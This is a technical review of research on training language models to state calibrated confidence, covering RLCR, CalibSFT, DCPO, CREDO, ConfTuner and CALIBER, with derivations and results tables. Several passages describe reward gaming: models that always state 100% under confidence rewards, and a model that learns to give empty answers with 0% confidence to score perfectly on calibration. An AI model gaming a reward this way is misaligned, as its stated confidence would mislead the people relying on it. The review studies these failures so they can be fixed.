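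But coherent probabilities can still be wrong. Suppose a model gives Sydney a 90% chance of being Australia's capital, Canberra 7% and Melbourne 3%. These probabilities are coherent, but swapping the numbers for Sydney and Canberra would leave the sum at 100%, so checking the sum can't show which version is right. It is also coherent to give one answer 100% and the rest 0%, or to divide the probability equally among all the answers. Coherence training can therefore expose doubts implied by a model's separate answers, but it can't correct a confident misconception.

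Calibration therefore still needs the outside source of truth that *Position* calls for. *Position* also warns that a model can satisfy a consistency measure in useless ways, such as by answering so cautiously that it never contradicts itself. It suggests combining consistency training with ordinary training, or limiting how far the model can drift.

The form of the reward also matters. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) describes a pilot experiment with vision models. The pilot sampled an option $a$ from the model and used $\log q(a)$ as the reward, where $q(a)$ is the target probability for $a$ that would make the model's probabilities coherent. If the target is 60% for one option and 40% for another, a model that matches it has an expected reward of $0.6\log0.6+0.4\log0.4=-0.67$. A model that always picks the first option gets a higher reward, $\log0.6=-0.51$, so this reward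 favors extreme probabilities.

In the pilot, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 5.6 to 26–27 percentage points. Subtracting $\log p(a)$ from the reward fixes the incentive, because matching the target then has an expected reward of 0, the highest possible, while always picking the first option still gets −0.51.

### Confidence as the reward

Rewarding a model for its own confidence gives it an even stronger incentive to exaggerate. If the reward is the stated probability $q$, the model does best by writing "100%" every time, whatever its chance $p$ of being right. Giving this reward only for right answers doesn't help, because the expected reward, $pq$, is also highest when $q$ is 100%. Honest probabilities earn the most only if the reward penalizes high numbers on wrong answers, as squared error does, and that requires knowing which answers are wrong.

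Rewarding agreement between the stated probability and P(True) would have the same problem if training could change both, because it could push both to 100%, where they agree perfectly. SECL avoids this by keeping its teacher fixed.

Most research on self-confidence rewards has aimed at accuracy, not calibration, and rewards the probability of the model's response instead of a stated number. Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, maximize the chance that two sampled responses $y$ to a question $x$ are identical:

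$$F=\sum_y p(y\mid x)^2.$$

This is highest when the model gives all its probability to one response. If there are only two possible responses and one has probability $s$, the slope of $F$ is $2(2s-1)$, so training strengthens whichever response is ahead. When asked for the capital of Australia, a model that answers "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40% moves towards 100% accuracy, while one with those shares reversed moves towards 0%. In both cases, all the model's samples end up giving the same answer, so answer consistency no longer shows which questions were hard.

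After 10 or 20 training steps on a set of competition problems without their answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's reported accuracy rose from 51.4% to 72.6% on MATH-500 and from 10.7% to 32.4% on Minerva Math, another set of math problems. Part of this gain may come from a weak starting point, since the researchers note that the original model often failed to function properly in their tests.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained models for much longer and found that such gains disappeared. It tested two rewards that need no answer key, on several models and kinds of problem. Self-certainty, which rewards confident token probabilities, made performance collapse in every setting. Majority voting, which treats the most common sampled answer as correct, helped only models specialized in math. A general-purpose 3-billion-parameter Qwen model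 improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output that maximized agreement.

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) traced how this happens by training three Qwen3 models on math with majority voting. The majority answers became steadily less accurate before performance dropped sharply. Each wrong majority made the same mistake more common, so the next majority was more likely to be wrong. Training stayed stable when the researchers left out the questions with wrong majority answers, but they needed an answer key to find those questions.

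The researchers then tested how few true answers were enough. Their method trains a classifier to predict which majority answers are wrong and where a correction would change the rewards most. With true answers for 20% of the questions, the method consistently beat majority voting alone, and its results came much closer to those from training on a full answer key. Training still collapsed when they chose at random which questions got true answers.

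### What RLMF rewards

Despite its name, reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF) takes most of its reward from sources other than the model's own judgment. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) aim to make a model's stated confidence match how consistently it gives the same answer, which they call faithful calibration. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital in every sample and states 100% confidence is perfectly faithful, although it is always wrong.

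During RLMF training, the model attaches a confidence to each sentence it writes. The main reward depends on how well these confidences match the agreement among its samples. Separate rewards cover correct answers, calibration against the truth and format, so RLMF needs an answer key.

The metacognitive part comes on top. The researchers calculate the share of sentences whose stated confidence is close enough to the agreement, $F_{\text{gold}}$, and ask the model to predict it, $F_{\text{pred}}$. The quality of this prediction is

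$$Z=1-(F_{\text{pred}}-F_{\text{gold}})^2.$$

RLMF multiplies a response's faithfulness advantage by $1+Z$ if the response is more faithful than the average of the model's other responses to the same prompt. Less faithful responses keep their original advantage. Suppose three of a response's four sentences are faithful, so $F_{\text{gold}}$ is 0.75, and the response is 0.2 above average. If the model predicts 0.75, $Z$ is 1 and the advantage doubles to 0.4. If it predicts 0.25, $Z$ is 0.75 and the advantage is still 0.35. Most of the extra reward therefore doesn't depend on how accurate the prediction is.

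Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 trivia questions and tested on ten datasets. The table shows faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. The Brier score measures how well the consistency of the model's answers, rather than its stated probability, matches whether those answers are correct.

| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score of answer consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
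| Llama 3.1 8B | Same rewards, without $Z$ | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RLMF | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | Same rewards, without $Z$ | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B | RLMF | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.19 |

RLMF made both models' stated confidence match the consistency of their answers much more closely. Qwen's consistency also became a better guide to whether its answers were right than it did with the ordinary rewards, but Llama's became a worse one.

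## Why can training fail even when the reward is sound?

A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities, but a model trained with one may not learn to state them. Reinforcement learning changes a model in small steps, and each step depends on the few responses the model happened to write. The main example here is RLCR, a method from Damani and colleagues. Its reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated probability.

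### Numbers that the model rarely writes

The experiments with RLCR and similar methods mostly use an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes a group of responses to each question, often eight. GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

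If none of the eight responses states a better probability, training cannot directly reinforce one. Suppose a model states a probability below 70% in only one of every hundred responses. The chance that a group of eight contains such a response is $1-0.99^8$, or about 8%.

Real models start from a similar position. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tested Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B on thousands of math problems, sampling ten responses to each. Fewer than 5% of the stated probabilities were below 50%, and most wrong answers also had high stated probabilities. The paper calls this starting distribution the model's confidence prior.

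They also derived how much it slows training. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model writes number $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for writing it, and $J$ the model's average reward over all numbers. The model computes a score $\eta_i$ for each number, and a higher score makes the number more likely. The effect of this score on the average reward is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J).$$

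The factor $\pi_i$ means that numbers the model rarely writes get small updates, however high their expected reward. Suppose a model answers some kind of question correctly 40% of the time, but states its confidence as "95" in 99% of its reports and "40" in the other 1%. Under squared error, the slope for "40" is 0.003. If the model wrote both numbers equally often, the slope would be 0.076, about 25 times as large.

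The slope is never zero, so the result is about how fast the model learns and doesn't show that it is stuck. The proof also treats GRPO's division by the standard deviation as a fixed factor, although in practice this division can enlarge small differences. But training runs are short, and a model may still write only 90, 95 and 100 at the end. On questions it gets right 40% of the time, its expected squared error would then be at least $0.24+0.5^2=0.49$, compared with 0.24 for stating 40%.

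When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and two similar methods, ECE fell during training from about 0.25 to between 0.08 and 0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. Eight responses to the same question contained only about five different numbers on average. The researchers conclude that the model mostly shifted between a few frequently used numbers to get its average right, without learning which answers were wrong.

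Their own tests after training show better results than the training curves. On eight sets of math problems, RLCR raised AUROC from 0.719 to 0.824. The curves may look worse because training kept only questions with both right and wrong responses, which leaves out the easiest distinctions. Still, the stated probabilities fell too little on harder problems. The RLCR model's accuracy was 39 points lower on Minerva Math than on MATH-500, but its average stated probability was only about 10 points lower.

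### Widening the range before reinforcement learning

CalibSFT, a proposed remedy, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times. If a share $s$ of the responses is right, each response gets the label $0.5s+0.5y$, where $y$ is 1 if that response is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a question with 30 right responses, the right ones get 80% and the wrong ones 30%. These labels average 60%, the model's accuracy on the question, but they also separate right responses from wrong ones.

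The model gets many questions either always right or always wrong, so 61% of the labels are exactly 0% or 100%. The researchers therefore train on 349 responses for each of 100 label values. The model learns to state the probability from all of these responses, but learns the reasoning and answer only from the correct ones.

Balancing the labels changes the mix of responses, so the labels may no longer match the model's accuracy. In practice this did little harm. With balancing, ECE fell from 0.164 to 0.142 and the Brier score rose from 0.166 to 0.173. The effective number of different values, which gives little weight to values the model rarely uses, rose from 3 to 30.

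The table shows results for Qwen3-8B after training on math problems. The "other" questions come from eight sets that include trivia and reading comprehension.

| Training | Accuracy, math | ECE, math | AUROC, math | Accuracy, other | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
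| RLCR only | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT alone made discrimination on the other questions worse, but reinforcement learning then raised it above its original level. Starting from CalibSFT also improved average ECE and AUROC for the four other reinforcement learning methods the researchers tried. The three most common numbers made up 68% of the confidence reports on math problems with RLCR alone, and 21% when CalibSFT came first.

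It is less certain that the wider range of numbers caused the improvement. CalibSFT also gives the model information from 50 graded answers per question, and on math it matches RLCR's ECE without reinforcement learning. The comparison of balanced and unbalanced labels measured the models before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether the wider range or the added information caused the improvement.

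Fine-tuning first can also reduce accuracy on some questions. Damani and colleagues tried it on 500 examples, with analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. On math, ECE after RLCR improved from 0.10 to 0.08, but accuracy on other kinds of questions fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. They suspect the model forgot some of its earlier abilities. CalibSFT caused no such drop.

A model's overconfidence can survive training even if no label or reward favors it. Fine-tuning a model on its own unchanged stated probabilities teaches it to repeat them. Reinforcement learning penalizes the overconfident probabilities, but the model rarely samples different ones.

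### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) propose a different explanation in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They argue that when a model is overconfident, training for calibration works against training for accuracy.

Their argument considers all the responses a model might write to one question. Let $R$ be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\phi$ be the confidence that goes with the response. The model's accuracy and confidence on the question are the averages of $R$ and $\phi$. Let $\ell$ be a calibration loss that compares the average confidence $c$ with the accuracy. The researchers compare the direction that most improves accuracy with the direction that most improves calibration, and derive

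$$\langle\nabla J_{\text{acc}},\nabla J_{\text{cal}}\rangle=-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\operatorname{Cov}(R,\phi).$$

A negative value means the two directions partly oppose each other. This happens when the model is overconfident, so that $\partial\ell/\partial c$ is positive, and is more confident in its right responses than in its wrong ones. For example, suppose a model is right half the time and states 95% for right responses and 85% for wrong ones. It can reduce its average confidence of 90% by writing the 95% responses less often, but then it is right less often.

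Damani and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for RLCR. They prove that its reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states the true probability that it is right, so calibration does not reduce accuracy. They assume that the model can choose any number for any answer. Under this assumption, the model in the example could keep its answers and change "95" to "55" and "85" to "45". Their theorem describes the model that maximizes the reward, while the conflict concerns the direction of a single training step. Both results could hold, because a step can still improve both accuracy and calibration when the directions that improve each only partly oppose each other.

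The derivation of the conflict is also incomplete, because it treats the accuracy inside the calibration loss as constant even though the other objective changes it. If the model in the example becomes right 60% of the time, its average confidence rises only from 90% to 91%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 40 points to 31. Since confidence lies between 0 and 1, moving probability from wrong to right responses can never raise average confidence by more than it raises accuracy. Once this effect is included, the conflict disappears for squared error. RLCR's actual reward doesn't favor wrong responses either, because a right response earns at least 0 and a wrong one at most 0, whatever confidence the model states for each.

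A better reason to train the two separately is how GRPO assigns credit. It normally applies one advantage to every token of a response. Suppose all eight responses to a question are right, and seven state 95% confidence while one states 90%. With correctness-only reinforcement learning, the rewards are equal and nothing changes. With RLCR's reward, the seven receive 0.9975 and the other receives 0.99. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, which is tiny here, so the response that states 90% gets an advantage of about −2.6. Training then makes all of its reasoning less likely, although its answer was right.

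DCPO, a method from Ma and colleagues, prevents this by computing separate advantages for correctness and confidence. The correctness advantage applies only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the confidence advantage applies only to the tokens that state the confidence. The target for the stated probability is halfway between the outcome and the share of correct answers in the group. The confidence reward is the negative of the absolute difference between the stated probability and this target.

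This reward is also flawed, because absolute distance is not a proper score. Suppose a model gets 60% of some kind of question right and can't tell which answers are wrong. If we ignore chance variation between groups, its targets are 80% for right answers and 30% for wrong ones. Always stating 80% gives an average penalty of 0.20, while always stating the correct 60% gives 0.24, so DCPO's reward favors overconfidence in this case.

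Separation clearly helped in one experiment. When Ma and colleagues removed it from DCPO, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258. Comparisons between DCPO and RLCR are more mixed. *On the Pitfalls* and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) later reran both methods.

| Experiment | Accuracy, correctness-only | Accuracy, RLCR | Accuracy, DCPO | ECE, RLCR | ECE, DCPO |
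|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, math | 72.9% | 72.7% | – | 0.10 | – |
| Ma and colleagues, math | 57.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, math | 64.2% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 0.145 | 0.122 |
| Fan and colleagues, math | 70.6% | 68.2% | 72.2% | 0.159 | 0.217 |
| Fan and colleagues, code | 58.1% | 55.3% | 57.6% | 0.075 | 0.153 |

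RLCR lost more than a point of accuracy only in the tests by Fan and colleagues. In the second row, the model trained only on correctness scored 57.4% when asked to state a confidence, which its training had not asked for. Without that request it scored 60.4%, about four points above RLCR. RLCR may have done well in the third row partly because training there discarded groups in which the responses were all right or all wrong. In such groups, differences in the stated confidence alone determine the advantages.

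### Reading the confidence instead of sampling it

RLCR and DCPO both train a model to state its confidence as a number sampled as text. Fan and colleagues identify two problems with this. Any variation in the number that a model writes after the same response adds to its expected squared error, and the model can avoid this only by always writing the same number after that response. This consistency is harmless in itself, but in their experiments the models also settled on a few values across different responses. On code, the DCPO model used only 10 different confidence levels, which limited where a user could set a cutoff.

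Writing the confidence as text also weakens the training signal. If a model writes "90" and the answer is wrong, its squared error is 0.81. This score alone doesn't show whether "80" would have been better, so the model has to sample "80" another time for the two to be compared. If the confidence $c$ is instead a continuous output, the squared error has a slope, $2(c-y)=1.8$, where $y=0$ because the answer is wrong. The slope shows that a lower value is better and how quickly the error falls.

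Their method, CREDO, adds two tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. The model writes its answer and an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a program then reads the probabilities of the two tokens, $P_H$ and $P_L$:

$$c=\frac{P_H}{P_H+P_L}.$$

If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the confidence $c$ is 75%. CREDO trains $c$ directly with squared error, while reinforcement learning trains the answer and the analysis. CREDO also gives more weight to answers whose outcome differs most from $c$, such as confident mistakes.

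The target is again halfway between the outcome and the group's accuracy. With squared error, this pulls the confidence in each answer towards the model's overall accuracy on the question. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time but can recognize one of its answers as certainly wrong, the best value of $c$ for that answer is 26%, not 0%. The researchers accept this bias because it makes the targets less noisy.

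Over three runs with Qwen3-8B on math, CREDO had an accuracy of 75.2%, an ECE of 0.103 and an AUROC of 0.933, compared with AUROCs of 0.831 for RLCR and 0.848 for DCPO. CREDO also transferred better from math to code, where its ECE was 0.138, compared with 0.228 for RLCR and 0.330 for DCPO.

To see how much damage sampling had done, Fan and colleagues kept the other trained models and replaced each written number with the average over the probabilities of the possible digits. This raised DCPO's AUROC on math only slightly, from 0.848 to 0.858, and lowered its ECE from 0.217 to 0.188. RLCR's AUROC rose from 0.831 to 0.852, but its ECE stayed at about 0.16. Removing the sampling noise after training was therefore not enough. They then varied how they trained the confidence, using a single run for each variant:

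| Variant, tested on math | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 |
| Same two tokens, trained through a reward | 69.5% | 0.262 | 0.869 |
| Average over digits, trained with squared error | 67.6% | 0.251 | 0.671 |
| Correctness-only training plus a separate predictor | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.902 |

The second row supports using a direct training signal. The third shows that such a signal isn't sufficient, since training the digits directly worked badly. The strongest competitor, in the last row, is a small predictor trained on graded answers, much like a probe. It nearly matched CREDO's calibration on math, but its ECE on code was 0.125, compared with CREDO's 0.052. Much of CREDO's lead in accuracy seems to come from the extra weight on surprising outcomes. Without that weight, its accuracy on math was 72.1%.

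In CREDO, the model writes only "high" or "low" and the confidence number comes from the token probabilities, so it is no longer a stated probability. Users who see only the text would need the program to display the number. ConfTuner shows that written numbers can also have a direct training signal when each number is a single token.

### Why the answer's own probability is a poor readout

CREDO needs extra tokens because a reasoning model's answer tokens mostly repeat the conclusion of its reasoning. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* tested this on three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions and judgments of whether prompts were safe. The researchers sampled 64 responses per question and recorded the probability of the token that stated the decision. That probability was above 0.99 in 95 to 99.9% of responses,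 depending on the model and task, whether or not the decision was right. Reinforcement learning therefore had almost no responses with lower confidence to strengthen, which is an extreme form of the problem with confidence priors.

When a model's reasoning was replaced with reasoning from another question that led to a different decision, the model switched to that decision in 92 to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1.

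Small differences between probabilities near 1 can still carry some information about which answers are correct. In the HotpotQA experiment by Damani and colleagues, the average probability of the answer's tokens was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36, but it ranked correct answers above incorrect ones slightly better than the confidence trained with RLCR did (AUROC 0.72 versus 0.69).

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* addresses this problem with a separate loss on the decision token. The loss moves the decision's probability towards 100% if the decision is right, and moves the probabilities of all the options towards equality if it is wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the other tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter model on safety judgments, ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.071, while accuracy fell from 88.8% to 88.5%. Accuracy fell more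 for the 4-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions, from 81.8% to 79.2%.

This loss also leaves some overconfidence by design. With $K$ options and a chance $p$ of being right, the loss is lowest when the chosen option has probability $p+(1-p)/K$. For a safety judgment with two options and an 80% chance of being right, that is 90%. At an accuracy of 88.5%, the average excess would be about 6 points, close to the measured error of 7. The researchers chose equal probabilities as the target for wrong decisions because pushing a wrong decision's probability lower could make the model write a decision that contradicts its reasoning.

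## Is a bare number or a full reasoning trace better for training?

A full reasoning trace is usually better for questions that the model has to work out, because reasoning about the problem tends to improve both its answers and its stated probabilities. It matters less whether the trace also discusses the model's uncertainty. One drawback of full traces is that the number is a tiny part of a long text, so developers may have to give it extra weight or its own reward.

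The evidence on this question is indirect. A direct test would fine-tune the same model on the same questions with corrected numbers, once with full traces and once with short ones, but a search found no such study. The test would also be hard to make fair, because a model trained on short traces may stop reasoning and get more questions wrong. If it gets 80% of some kind of question right with reasoning and 40% without, a label of 80% is correct for the full traces but far too high for the short ones.

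### The closest controlled comparison

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, once with only the answers and once with a rationale before each answer. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales, and the researchers kept only those that led to the right answer. They measured confidence as the share of ten sampled answers that agreed, rather than as a probability stated by the model.

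Training with rationales improved calibration on 12 of the 18 tasks compared with training on answers alone, but it lowered accuracy on 11. The largest calibration gains were on four sets of math problems and one set of science questions, where ECE averaged 0.059 with rationales and 0.506 without.

Calibration improved mostly on tasks where accuracy also improved. Across the tasks, the reduction in ECE was roughly 0.75 times the gain in accuracy, plus 0.05. If a model's confidence stayed equally high while its accuracy rose, each point of accuracy gained would reduce overconfidence by one point. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the model giving better answers rather than getting better at judging them.

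### Does reasoning about the problem help?

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with versions that do not reason at length, on six question sets. The reasoning models' stated probabilities were better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The count may be slightly off, because the published figures for QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode are identical on every test, probably because one set was copied by mistake.

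In a second experiment, Yoon and colleagues changed only the prompt, showing ordinary models three examples of long reasoning in which the writer tries alternatives and backtracks. For GLM-4-32B on trivia, ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Accuracy rose by less than two points, so better answers can't explain the improvement in stated probabilities.

The researchers edited the reasoning traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to find out which parts mattered, then had the model read the edited text and state its confidence again. NonambigQA is a set of factual questions, each with a single clear answer.

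| Text before the stated probability | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the part about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
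| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking increased ECE the most. With only the steps that supported the final answer left, ECE was about as bad as with no reasoning at all. This makes sense, since anyone who reads only the case for "Sydney" will be too confident in it. The result suggests that developers should not tidy up reasoning traces before training on them, but the researchers only tested how one model read edited text and did not train on the edited traces.

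In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was fine-tuned on 800,000 examples, most of them long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. On problems from the AIME, a hard math competition, ECE fell from 0.752 to 0.240, while accuracy rose from 10% to 66%. If all of the calibration error is overconfidence, the average stated probability also rose, from about 85% to 90%, so ECE fell because of better answers rather than lower stated probabilities. AUROC improved from 0.695 to 0.813.

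The long traces did not help on obscure facts. On SimpleQA, ECE rose from 0.623 to 0.702. The model also declined to answer far fewer questions, with refusals across two sets of factual questions falling from 2,492 to 76.

#### When more reasoning makes calibration worse

Yoon and colleagues found that adding "Wait" to the end of a model's reasoning, to force it to continue, did not reliably improve calibration. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident when judging how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. Reasoning models got only 48.7% of these judgments right. With a search tool, accuracy reached 89.3%, because the models had lacked facts that longer reasoning did not supply.

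Reasoning can also make stated confidence less reliable on logic problems. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after solving a problem. Confidence stated afterward was often better, but for Claude on logic problems, ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. Writing a long argument for a wrong answer may increase the model's confidence in that answer.

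### Does it help to write about uncertainty?

Removing the part about confidence from the traces had only a small effect on ECE, which even fell slightly on NonambigQA. Yoon and colleagues conclude that good stated probabilities come mainly from thinking about the question. The AUROC results support this less clearly, because on NonambigQA AUROC fell by 0.031 without the part about confidence and by 0.021 without alternatives and backtracking.

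Damani and colleagues tested the effect of written uncertainty analysis in a model trained with RLCR. After answering, the model writes an analysis of what could be wrong with its answer, then states its confidence as a number. The researchers removed this analysis from the RLCR model at test time and added one to a model trained only for correctness.

| Training on HotpotQA | Analysis at test time | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, six other sets | Tokens per response, HotpotQA |
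|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |
| Correctness only | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 | 224 |
| RLCR | No | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |
| RLCR | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |

The analysis helped both models, but the reward helped much more. Without the analysis, the RLCR model kept about four fifths of its improvement over the model trained only for correctness, while using less than half as many tokens. This doesn't show how well RLCR would work with bare numbers from the start, because the model had always written an analysis during training. Writing analyses may have taught the model something it could still use without them, or the unfamiliar format may have made its numbers worse than if it had been trained to give bare numbers.

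Damani and colleagues also tested whether the analysis contains information that the solution lacks. They trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was right, some from solutions alone and others from solutions with an analysis but no confidence number. Classifiers with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters did better with the analysis, while those with 7 billion did about equally well with or without it. The analysis seems mostly to spell out doubts that a capable reader could find in the solution.

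The quality of the analysis may matter more than its presence. On math, the RLCR model's analyses were generic and often unrelated to the steps of the solution. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on analyses by DeepSeek-R1 before RLCR, its final AUROC was 0.78, up from 0.67 with RLCR alone. This extra stage lowered accuracy on other kinds of questions, mostly because of a formatting fault. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt raised accuracy from 43.8% to 49.8%, close to the 50.9% of RLCR alone.

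Before RLCR, SaySelf (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trained models to give a self-reflective rationale with their confidence and used the Brier score as a reward in reinforcement learning. Damani and colleagues note that this reward covered only calibration and that SaySelf was tested only on tasks that need little reasoning. Its results therefore provide little evidence about long reasoning traces.

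### What long text costs

Fine-tuning adds up the loss over every token. If a response has 300 tokens and the number takes up three of them, the number accounts for 1% of the tokens that the model learns to imitate. Xi and colleagues therefore used a weighted loss for Qwen3-14B,

$$L=-\sum_t w_t\,\log P(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

in which $w_t$ is greater than 1 for the tokens of the final number and equal to 1 for all others. If the weight were 3, for instance, the number's share of the total in the example would rise to about 3%. For a model that could fit every token perfectly, the weights would make no difference, because they don't change the best prediction for any one token. They matter because training is short and the tokens compete for the same updates.

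Dropping the extra weight made the results slightly worse. Out-of-domain ECE rose from 0.113 to 0.129, and AUROC fell from 0.783 to 0.768. Xi and colleagues used no extra weight for Ministral 3 8B because its responses give the number twice, once inside the reasoning and once after it.

A developer could avoid the problem by training only the final number, as ConfTuner does with its squared-error loss. But the number may then no longer match the text before it. For example, the model might write "I'm about 90% sure" and end with 55. About 22% of Qwen3-14B's responses also state a confidence in the reasoning. Among these, ConfTuner's final number differed from the earlier one by more than 20 points in 28.0%, compared with 0.5% for the original model. With relabelled full traces, the share was only 0.1%, because relabelling changes both numbers and the filter rejects traces whose wording doesn't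 fit.

These conflicts affect about 6% of all ConfTuner responses, and a user who sees only the final number won't notice them. They matter if people read the reasoning to decide whether to trust the number. The final number may well be the better one, since ConfTuner had a higher AUROC on unfamiliar questions than the relabelled models did.

### Should training change the reasoning?

A developer can mask the reasoning, which means keeping it in the text but excluding it from the update. The model still has the reasoning in its context when it writes the number, but training does not directly make the reasoning tokens more or less likely. Jang and colleagues masked both the reasoning and the answer, and calibration on math still improved a lot. Masked reasoning can still change, because the same weights produce all of the text. Jang and colleagues report that their model began to check its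 own work, although the training data contained no instruction to do so.

Masking is more important in reinforcement learning, where a reward for a good number can also reinforce whatever came before it. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness on HotpotQA and continued training with squared error as the only reward. When the update covered the whole response, accuracy fell to zero because the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which earn a perfect calibration score. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% when the update covered only the analysis and the number.

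The masked model was still worse calibrated than the RLCR model, which also learned from rewards for right answers. Its ECE was 0.08, against 0.03 for RLCR, and its AUROC was 0.53, against 0.69. This doesn't prove that training the reasoning helps calibration, because the masked model started from an overconfident model that rarely wrote low numbers, while RLCR started from the base model.

#### Forecasts without an answer to protect

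The strongest case for bare numbers comes from forecasting. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state a team's chance of winning partway through an American football game, so the probability was itself the answer. Scoring that probability against the game's result during training made calibration worse, and the researchers give two reasons.

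The outcome of a single game is a noisy training target. Suppose a team has a 70% chance of winning. If it wins, a forecast of 90% has a squared error of 0.01, while the correct forecast of 70% has an error of 0.09, so the exaggerated forecast scores better seven times in ten. It scores worse on average because its error when the team loses is 0.81, compared with 0.49 for the correct forecast, but a model needs many games to learn this. Singh and colleagues replaced the single outcome with the share of past games that teams won from a similar position. If that share is 70%, a forecast of 90% always scores worse than a forecast of 70%.

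The other reason is that the updates corrupted the reasoning. The researchers prevented this by either having the model state the number directly or masking the reasoning. With direct prediction, the model became as well calibrated as the betting market. With masking, the forecast still followed from the reasoning, which was not the case after ordinary training on the full text.

This result may not carry over to questions that require reasoning. A simple table of past win rates matched the trained model's Brier score, so reasoning could add little. In question answering, rewarding correct answers also encourages sound reasoning, an incentive that is missing when a forecaster is trained only on the score of its stated probability.

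### CALIBER: a number before and after reasoning

A model can state a probability before it reasons and another after it finishes. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, argue that these probabilities measure different things and so need different training targets. The target for the first should be the model's chance of solving the problem, and the target for the second should be the chance that the answer it wrote is right.

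For each problem, the model writes a group of $N$ responses. If $c_i$ is 1 when response $i$ is right and 0 when it is wrong, the rewards for the two numbers are

$$R_{\text{before}}=1-\Bigl(p_{\text{before},i}-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}c_j\Bigr)^2,\qquad R_{\text{after}}=1-(p_{\text{after},i}-c_i)^2.$$

CALIBER also rewards right answers and correct formatting. If six of eight responses are right, the target for the first number is 75% in all eight. The target for the second number is 100% in the six right responses and 0% in the two wrong ones.

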